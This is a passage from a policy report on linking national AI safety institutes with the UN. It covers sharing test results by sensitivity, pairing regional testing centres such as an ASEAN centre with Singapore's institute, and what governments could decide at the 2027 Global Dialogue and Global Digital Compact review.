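Officials would probably keep too much secret, because they would get into more trouble for a leak than for an unnecessary delay. A fixed date for reviewing each withheld result would help. The British institute has already been fairly open about GPT-6.2 Astra, publishing its findings even though results for a released model fall in the "Gray Area".

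A more basic weakness is that Thurnherr starts from British and American interests. A cyber incident at a developer would fall under "High Trust", yet Barbados may need to know about it at once. Thurnherr does allow for less detailed reports, so every country could receive an urgent alert on how to protect itself, without a description of the vulnerability in the developer's systems.

Thurnherr also expects to revise the framework often. For example, it assumes that the British and American institutes depend on developers' goodwill, but they would depend on it less if they gained the power to demand information.

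### Pairing institutes with regional centres

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN Panel. Few of them are likely to build an institute like Britain's. The Future Society suggested in *Safer together* that groups of countries could instead share a regional institute, and pointed to the EU's place in the network as a model. It also wanted the network to work with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

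Southeast Asia took a first step in 2025, when Malaysia, as chair of ASEAN, led the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi that the region needed institutions that could outlast any one government, enforce standards and prepare for new kinds of AI. At the same session, World Bank Vice President Sangbu Kim said poorer countries should work closely with governments and companies that already had this experience. For example, he said, a large technology company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, could teach others what it learned.

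None of them proposed pairing each regional centre with a particular institute, but that would be a practical way to combine their ideas. Singapore could go first because it belongs to both ASEAN and the institutes' network. It might work as follows:

1. Southeast Asian governments tell a regional centre which AI systems they plan to buy.
2. Singapore's institute lends the centre experienced testers and helps it set up secure computers.
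3. Specialists from the region write tasks in their own languages, based on local law and common local frauds.
4. The two teams run the tests together and give the results to the ministries.
5. The centre offers its best tasks to the network for a future joint test, and runs more of the tests itself each year.

The centre could also pass on urgent incident alerts. In East Africa, Kenya's institute would be the obvious partner, though it might need support from a larger institute.

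Of the five links, pairing would do the most to help countries develop their own skills, and it would give them some influence over which dangers the network studies. The governments in the region and the partner institute would have to agree to it. Developers' consent would matter less, because a centre could begin with open models and products that ministries had already bought.

This would probably also be the most expensive link. Salaries and computers would cost money every year, and tests of dangerous capabilities would need much stronger security than tests of a health chatbot. Kim said that AI safety was underfunded and that governments should set money aside for it when they design a system, but did not announce funding. Placing the work in one of the training centres that states have nominated to the UN-supported network would save the cost of a new building.

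A centre could lose its partner in a political dispute, end up translating its partner's tests without choosing any of its own, or lose its best people to technology companies. Gobind warned that rules without an agency to enforce them are only "strong on paper". If no ministry is willing to reject a product that fails a test, there is little point in running the test. The partners should decide at the start when the centre will be ready to work alone, and what a ministry will do with a bad result.

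### What governments could decide in 2027

The institutes could start work on all five links without waiting for the UN. Their network usually meets alongside larger events and could do so at the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. UN member states will have two opportunities of their own that year.

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. According to the UN, the co-chairs are Ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. South Korea adheres to the OECD AI Principles and belongs to GPAI and the institutes' network, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has joined none of the three.

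As they seek the "common understandings" the UN General Assembly asked for, the co-chairs could, for example, get governments to name comparable evaluations and rapid incident alerts as priorities. The co-chairs cannot create a new body or give an institute orders. Even agreeing on a list of priorities will take some negotiating. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that, according to the first co-chairs, governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

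The UN Panel's next annual report will inform the May meeting. If the Panel again takes about three months to write it, the institutes would probably have to send their results by early February.

The common understandings will then feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. States could use the review to let the Panel request new tests from the institutes, but this may depend on how broadly they define the review's scope beforehand. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that this procedural decision could settle the UN's role in governing technology, perhaps before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. Governments that want the review to cover the institutes should therefore ask for this now.

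The General Assembly's resolution does not mention the institutes, so the UN decisions in this table are possibilities and not items on an agenda.

| Link | Possible without the UN | Global Dialogue, 3–4 May 2027 | Compact review, September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results for the UN Panel | Institutes send published results | Governments name comparable testing as a priority | States let the Panel request new tests |
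| Incident reports and alerts | Institutes and Paris Call signatories run a trial | Governments name rapid warnings as a priority | States ask for alerts to reach every UN member |
| International standards | Institutes take the July 2026 guidance to national standards bodies | Governments say which standards they need first | States encourage the use of finished standards |
| Sharing by sensitivity | Britain and the United States set rules for their institutes | Governments ask for yearly counts of withheld results | No UN decision needed |
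| Regional centres | Singapore and its neighbours start a pilot | Governments name regional testing as a priority | States agree on how to fund more centres |
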